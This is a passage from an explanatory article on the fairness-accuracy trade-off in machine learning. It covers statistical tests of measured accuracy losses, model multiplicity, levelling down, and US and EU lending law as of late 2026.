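Reweighing left balanced accuracy within half a point of the baseline for both models. The prejudice remover, which works only with logistic regression here, lowered balanced accuracy by 4 points without narrowing the gaps more than reweighing did. Reweighing narrowed the selection gap by 4.4 points for logistic regression but only 1.3 points for the forest, because the forest started with smaller gaps.

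The recall gaps are harder to interpret because their standard deviations across the five parts were about 3 to 4.5 points, as large as the gaps themselves. The clearest results are the 4-point loss under the prejudice remover and the narrower selection gap under reweighing. Mosteiro and colleagues count a positive prediction as an advantage and found that men received more of them. But one use they propose for the model is finding patients at risk of taking these drugs for too long, and whether being flagged helps or burdens a patient depends on what the hospital does next.

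*Accuracy-fairness trade-off in ML for healthcare* (Dehghani, Paiva and colleagues, 2025) compared interventions on predictions of breast cancer, stroke and Alzheimer's disease, and found that a different intervention did best for each disease. Adversarial debiasing improved fairness by 95% on breast cancer without reducing accuracy. Reweighing improved it by 41% on stroke, and reject option classification by nearly 50% on Alzheimer's. Combining interventions at several stages did not consistently help and often lowered accuracy. These percentages are relative, so a 95% improvement on a small gap may affect fewer patients than a 41% improvement on a large one.

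### Property tax: better data instead of an intervention

US counties set property taxes in proportion to an estimate of what each home would sell for. The model predicts an amount rather than a class, so recall and selection rate don't apply, but the comparison is still useful because the records cover nearly the whole country. Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, used 26 million sales between 2018 and 2023 from 2,844 of the 3,007 counties.

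Their accuracy measure is the average percentage error between the estimate and the sale price. Their fairness measures test for regressivity, where owners of cheap homes pay tax on a larger share of the true value than owners of expensive homes. If a county values a $100,000 home at $120,000 and a $1,000,000 home at $800,000, the first owner pays 50% more tax per dollar of true value. The existing assessments were regressive in 98% of counties. Assessors have few columns of data, and estimates from sparse data tend towards the local average, which is too high for cheap homes and too low for expensive ones.

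Smith and colleagues added variables to the data and applied no fairness intervention. In the first experiment, they trained two linear models for each of 2,059 counties, one with three facts about each property and the other with up to twelve more, and tested both on the latest year of sales. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 counties, and both improved in 907 of those. In the second experiment, they trained random forests on the existing assessments, with and without public census data about the neighbourhood. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 238 of 1,619 counties, and both improved in 229 of those.

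These shares exclude counties where only one of the measures changed or neither did, which make up 56% of counties in the first experiment and 85% in the second. Among the remaining counties, the agreement is partly due to how fairness is defined. Under this definition, perfect price estimates are also perfectly fair, as a perfect classifier is under equal opportunity.

Accuracy can still improve while the tax becomes more regressive, as happens when owners of expensive homes appeal against assessments that are too high. In Cook County, Illinois, owners in the top fifth of sale prices appealed four times as often as those in the bottom fifth. Smith and colleagues also warn that trade-offs may be more common where assessors already get as much as they can from their data. Counties with crude models have room to improve both accuracy and fairness, and so does a lender whose baseline is an untuned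 logistic regression.

### Later periods, real budgets and the choice of projects

Most benchmark experiments draw their training and test rows at random from one table, so they don't show what happens when the population changes. In the jail data, Hispanic people made up about 11% of each period, and their recall relative to white people varied much more between periods than Black people's did. Rodolfa's team also tried choosing the best model separately for each group, but this did worse at equalising recall for Hispanic people, probably because the model that looked best on so few people was often best by chance. When they resampled the data to raise the Hispanic share, the method caught up at shares above 20%. A random split within one period would have tested neither the changes over time nor the agency's real list length.

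A jail booking reflects police decisions as well as a person's need for mental health care, so equal recall on bookings means an equal chance of help among people the police arrest. The precision figures do not measure whether outreach kept anyone out of jail.

The selection of projects probably makes the losses look smaller than they typically are. Three of Rodolfa's four settings came from the team's own partnerships, and the team designed the fourth to resemble them. Agencies that share confidential records with researchers for years are likely to have usable data and an interest in fairness. A project in which the model predicted badly for one group, which is when the team expects a larger loss, may end before anyone writes it up. A lender that found a 30% loss of profit would have little reason to publish it. Four counterexamples can refute the claim that fairness always greatly reduces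 accuracy, but they cannot establish how often the loss is small. That requires a sample that nobody chose for its results, and among these studies only the property tax data, which cover 95% of US counties, come close.

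## How much a measured drop changes with the data split and the analysis

A measured two-point loss of accuracy depends on which rows were used for training and testing, and on many choices about settings and data cleaning. Each of these needs its own check. An interval calculated from the test rows doesn't account for how the loss would vary with a different training sample, and repeating the split many times doesn't show what the loss would have been against a better baseline model.

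### Which people are in the test set

Suppose the lender's 1,000 applicants are a random sample from a much larger pool, and that both models are already trained. Intervention 1 changes the decision for 60 people in B, of whom 20 are qualified. So 20 decisions become right, 40 become wrong and 940 stay as they were. If b decisions become right and c become wrong among n people, then

change = (b − c) / n

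standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

The standard error is how much the change would typically vary between samples of the same size. Here it is √(60 − 0.4) / 1,000, or 0.77 points. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side, so the interval for the −2.0-point change in accuracy runs from −3.5 to −0.5 points. For recall, n is the 320 qualified applicants, b is 20 and c is 0.

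| | Change (points) | Paired 95% interval | Interval if the models had separate test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention 1, accuracy | −2.0 | −3.5 to −0.5 | −5.4 to +1.4 |
| Intervention 1, recall | +6.25 | +3.6 to +8.9 | −0.7 to +13.2 |
| Intervention 2, accuracy | −2.0 | −3.96 to −0.04 | −5.4 to +1.4 |
| Intervention 2, recall | −18.75 | −23.0 to −14.5 | −26.2 to −11.3 |

The last column shows why pairing matters. The formula for separate samples has to allow for one sample containing more hard cases than the other by chance. The lender's models judged the same people, so a hard case tends to lower both accuracies. A paper that reports 82.0% ± 2.4 for the baseline and 80.0% ± 2.5 for the intervention seems to show no clear difference, although the drop is clear once the decisions are paired. Readers can't calculate the paired interval from the two accuracies alone, because it also depends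 on how many decisions changed in each direction. Interventions 1 and 2 both score 80.0%, but Intervention 2 has a wider interval because it changes 100 decisions, while Intervention 1 changes 60.

Gaps between groups are much less certain than accuracy. Under Intervention 1, recall is 75% in both groups, but group B has only 80 qualified people. The 95% interval for the recall gap runs from −11 to +11 points, so the gap in the wider population could be substantial even though the measured gap is zero. Pairing doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because the two groups consist of different people.

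An intervention has to do well on both accuracy and the gap, which is harder to establish than doing well on either alone. *Uncertainty in Fairness Assessment* (Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues, 2023) simulates many versions of each group's true and false positives and negatives that are consistent with the test results, then counts how often one method beats another on both measures. On Adult, a support vector machine had 84% accuracy and a recall gap of 7 points, against 83% and 9 points for a model trained under a fairness constraint. The support vector machine looks better on both measures, but the estimated probability that it is better on both was only 0.41. On German Credit, a method with 73% accuracy and a 5-point gap had a 0.305 probability of beating one with 71% accuracy and an 11-point gap on both measures.

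These probabilities may be too pessimistic, because the simulation appears to draw each method's results separately, which loses the benefit of pairing. It gave a method with 69% accuracy and a 5-point gap only a 0.23 probability of beating one with 61% and a 15-point gap, and found the two about equally likely to be the more accurate, which is hard to believe. Even if the 1,000 people in German Credit carried no more information than 100 independent ones, an eight-point lead would leave only about a one-in-eight chance that the other method was actually more accurate.

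### Repeating the split

The usual remedy for a lucky or unlucky test set is to split the data several times. Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018), in *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, ran fairness interventions and ordinary models on ten random splits of each of five datasets, training on two-thirds of the rows. The results of a single algorithm varied widely between splits, which they say nobody had reported before. On Adult, with sex as the protected characteristic, a logistic regression with a covariance limit seemed to offer the best balance of accuracy and fairness, but its ratio of selection rates varied so much between splits that they thought it might be a worse choice. They recommend reporting both success and stability over a moderate number of random splits.

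Barrainkua and colleagues repeated ten-fold cross-validation on German Credit 10,000 times. This procedure divides the table into ten parts and tests on each in turn after training on the other nine. Even the ten-fold averages changed with how the rows were divided, and the recall gap changed more than accuracy did. Post-processing for equal recall was the least stable method.

Repeated splits also make results look more certain than they are. With ten folds, any two training sets share eight-ninths of their rows, so the ten results are not independent. Barrainkua and colleagues correct for this by dividing the counts by 1 + (K − 1)ρ, where K is the number of folds and ρ is the correlation between their results. A common approximation sets ρ to 1/K, the share of rows in each test part. With ten folds, the divisor is 1.9, so 1,000 rows count as about 526.

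The same reasoning applies to the benchmark study by Chen and colleagues, which tested significance over 50 random splits with 30% of the rows held out. If ρ is 0.3, the divisor is 15.7 and the 50 runs hold about as much information as three independent ones. Small p-values in such a study are good evidence that an intervention lowers accuracy on that table, but much weaker evidence that it does so for new people from the same population. Running more splits doesn't strengthen the evidence about new people.

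### Which people are in the training set

A new random split changes both the training rows and the test rows, so the spread across splits reflects both changes. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, isolate the effect of the training rows by keeping the test rows fixed. They typically train 101 models, each on its own bootstrap sample, which has as many rows as the training set and is drawn from it at random with replacement.

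For each test person, they then calculate self-consistency, the probability that two models trained in this way make the same decision. If B₁ of the B models predict the positive class for someone and B₀ predict the negative class,

self-consistency = 1 − 2 × B₀ × B₁ / (B × (B − 1))

The value is 1 if all 101 models agree, 0.70 if they divide 83 to 18, and about 0.5 if they divide 51 to 50. At 51 to 50, the decision depends almost entirely on which past cases happened to be in the training data.

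With 101 random forests on COMPAS, about half of the test cases had a self-consistency below 0.7, and nearly a quarter were close to 0.5. Two forests trained the same way would therefore disagree about at least roughly a fifth of defendants. By comparison, Intervention 1 changes 6% of the lender's decisions. So retraining the baseline can change more decisions than a fairness intervention does, although many of the changes cancel out in overall accuracy. A researcher who trains each model once can't tell which changes came from the intervention.

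The problem is smaller on Adult, where most test cases scored above 0.9, though decisions about men were less consistent than decisions about women. Decision trees and random forests varied more than logistic regression. Even so, 100 logistic regressions on COMPAS all agreed about some people and split evenly on others.

Self-consistency does not measure whether decisions are correct. A lender that refuses everyone has perfect self-consistency, so an intervention that pushes a model towards a constant answer will raise it. The bootstrap may also exaggerate the disagreement, because each sample contains only about 63% of the distinct training rows and some models are sensitive to repeated rows.

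Cooper and colleagues use the measure to decide when to withhold a prediction. Their method takes the majority vote of the 101 models, but makes no prediction for anyone whose self-consistency is below a limit, here 0.75. On Adult, the error rate of the random forests fell from 17% to 8% among the people who still got a prediction, and was close to 40% among those who did not. On COMPAS, the rule would withhold a prediction from almost half of the defendants. Accuracy and recall are then measured only on people who are easier to classify, so they are not comparable with those of a baseline that makes a prediction for everyone.

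### Were the benchmarks unfair to begin with?

The most disputed claim in the paper is that most fairness benchmarks are close to fair before any intervention. Averaged over many models, the differences in error between groups were mostly below three points. The clearest exceptions were the gaps between the sexes in Adult and in the employment task from the newer census data. On this view, much of the unfairness in earlier studies arose by chance in the one model the researchers trained. An intervention that closes such a gap lowers accuracy to remove a difference that another training sample might not have produced.

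The evidence is weaker than the claim because the error rates don't seem to match the paper's definitions. The paper defines the false positive and false negative rates in the usual way, as shares of the people with each label. But in one of its COMPAS results, non-white defendants have a false positive rate of 20.4%, a false negative rate of 20.1% and a total error rate of 40.5%. The first two rates add up to the total, as they would if they were shares of the whole group.

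The lender's baseline model wrongly refuses 60 of the 600 people in A and 40 of the 400 in B. That is 10% of each group, so the gap is zero when errors are divided by group size, but recall is 75% in A and 50% in B. On Adult, Cooper and colleagues report false negative rates of 5.3% for women and 11.6% for men, also as shares of everyone in the group. About 11% of women and 31% of men in Adult have a positive label, so the random forests missed roughly 48% of the high-earning women and 37% of the high-earning men. Measured among high earners, the gap is about 11 points instead of 6, and women fare worse than men.

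Le Quy and colleagues found a 39-point recall gap between Black and white defendants on COMPAS. They used a single split and somewhat different groups, but the training sample alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap. This objection doesn't affect the finding that individual decisions are unstable, because self-consistency doesn't use the labels. The finding that the benchmarks are close to fair needs a new calculation with rates that condition on the label.

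A second difficulty is that an agency uses one model, not the average of a thousand. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no single model that matches the average figures. Among 1,010 random forests on COMPAS, one had an error rate 9 points higher for non-white defendants than for white ones, and another had an error rate 7 points higher for white defendants. Large disparities were rarer than small ones, but an unusual model would still affect the defendants it scored. One way to get the average behaviour in practice is to use an ensemble, which combines many models.

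Cooper's doctoral dissertation, *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), includes the same study. Others now cite the study more narrowly. For example, *Same Model, Different People* (2026) cites it for the point that nominal conclusions about fairness can mislead once the arbitrariness of individual decisions is considered.

Later researchers have also asked whether resampling is the right way to measure how arbitrary a decision is. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, distinguish variance across all the models a training procedure might produce from multiplicity, which is disagreement among models good enough to use. Cooper's team set no accuracy requirement, so some of the disagreement they measured may involve models a careful developer would reject. *Observational Multiplicity* (2025) defends the focus on data, arguing that any randomness in data collection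 leads to different models, so a full account of disagreement has to consider different datasets.

Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, apply self-consistency to a set of similarly accurate models. They used 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019 from prisons in Catalonia, where officials assess the risk of reoffending with a tool called RisCanvi. The models are weighted sums with whole-number weights, and Singh and Castillo searched among those close to the best for ones with small gaps in error rates. The models agreed about individuals substantially more than they would in the theoretical worst case, so having many good models need not make individual decisions arbitrary.

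This doesn't refute the COMPAS result, because the Catalan models share their training data and general form. We can't tell from their agreement how much a different sample of past prisoners would have changed the decisions. Singh and Castillo also propose giving each person the lowest risk that any of the models assigns. This settles disagreements in the prisoner's favour, but it flags only people whom every model flags, so recall for actual reoffenders stays the same or falls compared with using any one model.

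### Untuned baseline models

Some of the variation comes from choices that researchers can control. Most training algorithms have settings, called hyperparameters, that the researcher fixes before training, such as the maximum depth of a decision tree. Tuning means trying several values and keeping the one that works best on data reserved for the purpose.

Schelter, He and colleagues (2019), in *FairPrep*, inspected the code behind Friedler's benchmark and found that it tuned the fairness interventions but left the baseline models at their default settings. In an invented example, the lender's logistic regression with default settings is 79% accurate and has a 25-point recall gap. The researchers try 20 settings of an intervention, and the best one gives 80% accuracy and a 10-point gap. They report that fairness improved and accuracy rose by a point. If tuning the baseline in the same way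 would have given 82% accuracy, the intervention lowers accuracy by two points, and the reported gain appears only because the baseline wasn't tuned.

The benchmark code also chose the settings by their results on the test set, which makes accuracy look higher than it is. Suppose 20 settings are equally good, and any two of the resulting models disagree about 60 of 1,000 test applicants. The model that scores best will then look about one point more accurate than the average. If only the intervention's settings are chosen this way, a two-point loss will look like about one point. Choosing the settings on a separate validation set prevents this.

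Schelter and colleagues tested logistic regression and decision trees on German Credit with and without tuning, in combination with interventions on the data and the outputs, in 1,344 runs across 16 random seeds. In many cases the tuned models were more accurate and their fairness results varied less, so the team suggested that the instability in Friedler's results might be due to untuned baselines.

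That explanation is plausible but incomplete. Each test set had only 200 people, so an accuracy of 75% has a margin of error of about six points either way, which tuning can't remove. Tuning may also have pushed some models towards accepting nearly everyone, which gives stable fairness results on German Credit. Each group's selection rate would show whether this happened.

Other routine steps, such as scaling, can have a similar effect. On a table of 118 firefighters seeking promotion, logistic regression often scored below 50% when the numerical columns kept their original scales. Decision trees were unaffected, because a test such as "exam score above 70" works on any scale. An intervention that happened to rescale the columns would therefore look like a large improvement for logistic regression, but the rescaling would not affect a tree.

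Removing incomplete rows changes who is in the study. In Adult, 2,399 rows have missing values, and 14% of these have a positive label, compared with 24% of the complete rows. Country of birth is missing four times as often for non-white people as for white people. When Schelter and colleagues filled in the gaps instead of dropping the rows, the models were more accurate on the incomplete rows than on the complete ones, probably because a larger share of the incomplete rows were easy negative cases. The ratio of selection rates hardly changed. *FFB* (2023), a benchmark of training-stage methods, warns that small differences in how data is prepared and split can change measured performance significantly.

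### Running every combination of choices

Checking one choice at a time can miss choices that matter only in combination. A multiverse analysis, a method from psychology, lists the defensible options for every choice and runs the analysis with every combination. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024), in *One Model Many Scores*, adapted it to fairness with the census task of predicting public health insurance. They varied nine choices, including the type of model, the columns to drop, how to group ages and incomes, how to split the data and where to set the threshold, for a total of 61,440 combinations.

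The fairness measure was the larger of the recall gap and the false positive gap between any two racial groups. It spanned its full range, from 0 to 1, while accuracy ranged from 41.9% to 72.2%. The fairness measure and accuracy were only weakly correlated (0.19), and more accurate models tended to be slightly less fair. Repeating everything with five random seeds gave very similar results.

Simson and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in the fairness measure each choice accounted for.

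| Choice | Share of the variation |
|---|---|
| How the split balances labels and racial groups | 37.5% |
| Combination of the split and the threshold | 31.3% |
| Threshold | 8.1% |
| Each other choice or combination | below 1% |

The choice among logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees mattered far less than how the data were split, which few papers discuss. The split also changed which thresholds looked best. Models that treated only the 10% with the lowest scores as uncovered were the least fair on average when the split balanced the labels, but the fairest with every other kind of split.

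The measured fairness of a finished model also depends on how a researcher evaluates it. The team scored each model in 28 ways, for example with all minority groups merged or only on residents of Los Angeles. For 94.5% of the models, the highest and lowest fairness scores differed by at least 0.9, although the predictions were the same. Someone could therefore choose an evaluation that makes a model look fair.

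These ranges overstate the uncertainty in an ordinary study. The measure is the largest gap between any two racial groups, and the smallest group makes up about 0.01% of the data. If two people in that group have positive labels in the test rows, its recall can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so one changed prediction can move the score by half its range. The accuracy range is wide because some thresholds predict public coverage for 90% of people, which guarantees many errors when nationally only about 30% of those in the dataset have it. Simson and colleagues also included options they advise against, such as leaving small racial groups out of the evaluation.

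The study didn't include fairness interventions, so it doesn't show how much a measured loss of accuracy depends on these choices. Its method can easily be extended to test this. For each combination of choices, a researcher can train the baseline model and the intervention on the same rows, test both on the same held-out rows, and record the change in accuracy and recall. If accuracy falls by one to three points in nearly every combination, a reported loss of two points is a fair summary. If the results range from a gain of two points to a loss of six, the reported figure mostly reflects the analyst's choices.

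To decide which choices to vary, a study can use the distinction Ganesh and colleagues draw between intentional choices, which a developer makes knowing their effect, conventional ones made out of habit, and arbitrary ones such as the random seed. A lender that sets its threshold from the cost of a bad loan can keep that threshold fixed, but should vary default settings and seeds. A study need not run every combination. When Simson and colleagues analysed a random 1% of their combinations, about 600, they found almost the same importance for the most influential choices as in the full set, though the ranking of the minor ones was unreliable.

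## How to judge whether a drop is acceptable

Once the lender has an interval for its two-point loss, it still has to decide whether to use the altered model. It can use statistics to test whether the loss is smaller than a stated limit, but it has to set that limit by considering the consequences of the errors and which people it may make worse off.

### A margin fixed before the test

Researchers often treat a non-significant difference in accuracy as evidence that debiasing did not reduce accuracy, but a small sample can make a real drop non-significant. Medical researchers face the same problem when they want to show that a safer or cheaper drug works about as well as the standard one, so they use a non-inferiority test. Before seeing any results, they set a margin, the largest loss of effectiveness they would accept. The new drug passes only if the 95% confidence interval for the difference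 excludes any loss larger than the margin, so a study too small to do this fails.

Intervention 1 lowers the lender's accuracy by 2.0 points, with a paired interval from −3.5 to −0.5. It meets a 4-point margin because the largest plausible loss is 3.5 points. It is unclear whether it meets a 3-point margin, because the interval includes losses both larger and smaller than 3 points. It would clearly break that margin only if the whole interval lay below −3.

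More test data could settle the 3-point case. If a share d of decisions changes and the true loss is L, the number of people needed for an 80% chance of meeting a margin M is roughly

n = 7.84 × (d − L²) / (M − L)²

With d = 0.06, L = 0.02 and a margin of M = 0.03, the lender needs about 4,700 applicants. If M is 0.025, it needs about 18,700.

The lender has to fix the margin in advance and give a reason for it, because anyone who has already seen the 3.5-point drop can choose a margin of 4. Drug researchers usually base the margin on how much better the standard drug does than a placebo. The equivalent for a classifier is its lead in accuracy over always predicting the most common class. A 3-point margin would allow the lender to lose about a fifth of its 14-point lead. On the Bank data, where the lead is 0.3 points, a model that finds no customers would fall within the same margin.

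Accuracy should be judged together with recall. Intervention 2 also meets the 4-point accuracy margin, though barely (−3.96 to −0.04), but its overall recall falls by between 14.5 and 23.0 points. It would fail a separate 5-point margin for recall. Margins for small groups are harder to meet. If five of B's 80 qualified applicants lose their loans and five others gain one, B's recall doesn't change, but the interval extends about 8 points on either side of zero. The lender therefore can't show that B's recall stayed within 5 points, even though it measured no loss.

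### What each kind of error costs

A margin for accuracy gives equal weight to a missed qualified applicant and a wrong acceptance. If a missed qualified applicant is instead r times as bad as a wrong acceptance, the total harm, measured in wrong acceptances, is r × false negatives + false positives.

| | Total cost | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline model | 100r + 80 | 130 | 180 | 380 |
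| Intervention 1 | 80r + 120 | 160 | 200 | 360 |
| Intervention 2 | 160r + 40 | 120 | 200 | 520 |

In the first comparison of the two interventions, Intervention 1 has a lower cost than the baseline only if r exceeds 2, and Intervention 2 only if r is below 2/3. Between those values the baseline has the lowest cost, and the lender has to decide whether closing the recall gap is worth the extra cost. At r = 1.5, the extra cost equals that of 10 wrong acceptances for Intervention 1 and 50 for Intervention 2.

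The value of r depends on whose losses are counted. Under the profit assumptions of Kozodoi and colleagues, a repaid loan earns almost as much as an average default loses, so r is about 0.97. With loans of equal size, Intervention 1 would cut the lender's profit by about 15% and Intervention 2 by about 14%. A lender that looked only at profit would slightly prefer Intervention 2, which helps nobody in B. A qualified applicant who loses the chance to buy a home may put r much higher.

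Some researchers doubt that one number can weigh the two errors against each other. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026), Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues use the example of skin cancer detection software, where a missed melanoma can kill and a false alarm leads to an unnecessary examination. Multiplying one error by a fixed factor assumes that a death and the efficiency of a health service belong on the same scale, which they call a normative assumption in its own right. They add that keeping the two errors separate doesn't avoid the judgement, because someone must then set an acceptable level for each. Reporting the break-even values, 2 and 2/3, at least lets readers apply their own r.

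At r = 3, Intervention 1 should be compared with a baseline that uses a threshold of 0.25, because the current threshold of 0.5 suits r = 1. The lower threshold may already accept more people from B. The break-even value also has sampling error. Intervention 1 corrects 20 missed cases and adds 40 wrong acceptances in one sample of 1,000, so r has to reach about 3.8 before the 95% interval for the saving excludes zero.

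### Who loses, and whether anyone gains

Adding up losses over all applicants doesn't show who bears them. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that most fairness methods close gaps partly by levelling down, which means making the better-off worse off. Philosophers such as Derek Parfit had already raised this objection to the view that equality matters for its own sake. That view implies that a change is an improvement in one respect even if the better-off lose something and nobody gains.

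Their main example is an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. The developers can first reclassify uncertain Black patients from low risk to high risk. This finds more cancers but also causes more false alarms, so they stop when further false alarms become unacceptable. If a gap remains, they can then reclassify some white patients from high risk to low risk. This second step closes the gap in recall, but it misses more cancers among white patients and benefits no Black patient.

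Levelling down results from how researchers choose models. Selection rates are equal whenever a model accepts the same share of each group, whether that share is 0%, 100% or anything in between, and researchers pick the most accurate option. The threshold formulas show that this option lowers the advantaged group's selection rate as well as raising the disadvantaged group's. Raising the disadvantaged group all the way to the advantaged group's original rate would reduce accuracy further, because it would change decisions about which the model is more confident.

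The lender with moderately informative columns shows the size of the difference. Its applicants' probabilities run up to 0.8 in A and 0.4 in B. In the last column, the lender keeps A's selection rate and raises B's to match.

| | No constraint | Parity, smallest loss | Parity, levelling up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74.8% | 71.1% | 69.5% |
| Recall, A and B | 60.9% and 0% | 39.0% and 39.0% | 60.9% and 60.9% |
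| Loans per 1,000 applicants | 225 | 219 | 375 |
| Share of B's loans that default | – | 64% | 68% |

A 4-point margin for accuracy would admit the middle column and exclude the last, although recall is higher in both groups under levelling up.

Mittelstadt and colleagues also ran the introductory example of Fairlearn, a Microsoft toolkit, which applies exponentiated gradient to decision trees on Adult, but let the trees grow ten levels deep instead of four. Under each of the three fairness criteria they enforced, the rate rose in one group and fell in the other. Reweighing on German Credit had the same effect. They reject levelling down because it needlessly harms people where performance matters in itself, as in medicine, and because it shows a lack of equal concern and can stigmatise. They also argue that it serves neither the aims of equality law nor most theories of distributive justice.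 They instead propose minimum rates that every group must reach. With a recall floor of 70%, the lender would have to accept 16 more qualified people from B and could leave its decisions for A unchanged.

Several replies limit the objection, and the most important concerns scarcity. On a list of fixed length, B can gain places only if A loses them. Mittelstadt and colleagues object only to losses that do nothing for the other group, so their objection largely doesn't apply to such a list. People also compete for some goods whose number isn't fixed. If applicants from A and B bid for the same houses, fewer loans to A may make those houses cheaper for B.

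Another reply is that equality is only one value among several, so levelling down can be better in one respect and still worse overall. This defends equality as a value but gives little support to Intervention 2. A political argument goes further, holding that a powerful group that shares a bad service has a reason to demand a better one. This works only if the group knows that its service got worse, and Mittelstadt and colleagues find that the field rarely does the measurement and reporting needed to justify levelling down.

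The last reply is that levelling up also hurts people. In the table, it gives loans to 150 people in B, of whom about 100 default. Whether those borrowers are better off depends on what a default does to them. Minimum rates therefore also need an error-cost calculation, but they have the advantage of making the choice of level explicit. Pure levelling down is also less common on tabular benchmarks than the objection may suggest, since recall in the disadvantaged group usually rose when it fell in the other group.

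### Equally accurate models with smaller gaps

A drop is hard to defend if another model would have closed the gap without one. Suppose the lender finds a third model that accepts 168 qualified and 48 unqualified people from A, and 52 qualified and 32 unqualified people from B. Like the baseline, it approves 300 loans, 220 of them to qualified people, so its accuracy, overall recall and precision are the same. But its recall gap is 5 points (70% against 65%) instead of 25.

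Several models can reach similar accuracy on the same task, which researchers call model multiplicity. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) separates two forms. In procedural multiplicity, models with similar accuracy work differently internally, as a random forest and a linear model might. In predictive multiplicity, equally accurate models disagree about particular people, and only this form can change the gap between groups.

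According to *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), a company whose model falls short of the best achievable accuracy can almost certainly, with some effort, find an equally accurate model that is less discriminatory, though finding the least discriminatory one is difficult. If a model is already on the trade-off frontier, by definition its gap can't be reduced at the same accuracy. Ordinary models in use are seldom on the frontier, and the fairness results for untuned baselines suggest that many have room to improve.

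A search can also find models whose gaps are small only by luck, so the lender should choose the model on one set of applicants and measure its gap on another, as with tuned settings. The lender also needs a margin within which two models count as "equally accurate", because no sample can prove that two accuracies are identical.

The search matters because of the US doctrine of disparate impact, under which a policy can be unlawful because of its effects, even without intent to discriminate. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) describes how a case proceeds. The plaintiff shows that the policy affects one group much more than another. The firm then justifies the policy, for example by showing that a credit model predicts default reasonably well. The plaintiff can respond with a less discriminatory alternative, which would serve the firm's goals equally well with a smaller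 disparity. The lender's third model appears to be such an alternative. An intervention that loses two points may not qualify, because the firm can argue that it serves the goal less well.

### The law at the end of 2026

By 2024, various federal and state regulators had told firms to look for less discriminatory models. Federal agencies have since withdrawn from the disparate impact doctrine. Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 directed them to remove it from guidance, regulation and enforcement, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group.

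For lending, the main change is to Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Since 1977 it had contained an "effects test", the basis for disparate-impact claims. A final rule from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2026) removed the regulation's references to the test, with effect from 21 July 2026. Lawyers at Greenberg Traurig consider it unclear whether courts will agree with the Bureau's reading of the Act (*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, 2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the rule on 29 October 2026, according to a press release from the plaintiffs' side (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026).

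The Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. The housing department, HUD (2026), proposed removing its disparate-impact rules in January. But the Supreme Court accepted such claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, as NCSHA notes in *HUD Proposes Rescission of Disparate Impact Rule*, and an agency cannot overturn that ruling. The Act covers mortgages, so private plaintiffs can still bring these claims against mortgage lenders. Lenders can also face claims under state law. Fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September affirming that they will keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending, housing and employment, according to Smith (2026) in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*.

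An ordinary consumer lender in the United States therefore faces much less federal pressure to search than it did in 2024, but the legal obstacle to group-specific thresholds remains.

The EU AI Act instead sets duties for providers of "high-risk" AI systems, which include systems for credit scoring of individuals. Under *Article 15*, on the European Commission's site, these systems must reach "an appropriate level of accuracy", and their instructions must declare the accuracy levels and the measures used. *Article 10*, as artificialintelligenceact.eu prints it, requires measures to detect, prevent and mitigate bias. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that accuracy here means how well the system does its intended job, and the Act prescribes neither a metric nor a threshold. Providers must also document accuracy for the specific groups on which they intend to use the system. These duties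 do not set how much accuracy a provider may give up to reduce bias.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also widened the permission to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct bias. Organisations may process such data only where it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not work, and they must delete it afterwards. Technical standards could eventually define "appropriate" more precisely, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard, on quality management.

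### The dispute over the trade-off framing

All these tests start from the idea that a lender gives up accuracy to gain fairness. Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, object to four assumptions behind it:

- accuracy and fairness are inherently opposed;
- strict mathematical equality is an adequate model of fairness;
- researchers can measure accuracy and fairness without regard to historical context;
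- collecting more data on marginalised people is a reasonable way to soften the trade-off.

They argue that work built on these unexamined assumptions can itself create unfairness. Their case is strongest on the first and third assumptions. Labels record past decisions, and correcting the credit officer's labels turned Intervention 1's loss into a gain. The trade-off framing also affects what counts as a loss. The lender's baseline wrongly refuses half of B's qualified applicants, but a trade-off chart starts from that baseline, so only the 40 extra wrong acceptances under Intervention 1 appear as a loss due to fairness. The fourth assumption also hides a harm, because the people who supply the extra data lose privacy.

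Sam Corbett-Davies, Sharad Goel and colleagues make the opposing case in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018). They start from a decision-maker who has accurate probabilities and applies one threshold to everybody, so people with equal risk are treated equally. Error rates still differ between groups whenever the probabilities are distributed differently. In the moderate example, a common threshold of 0.5 gives a recall of 60.9% in A and zero in B without treating any two equally risky applicants differently. They call this the problem of inframarginality. Recall and false positive rates depend on everyone on one side of the threshold, including people far from it, so they are weak evidence of whether the threshold is fair.

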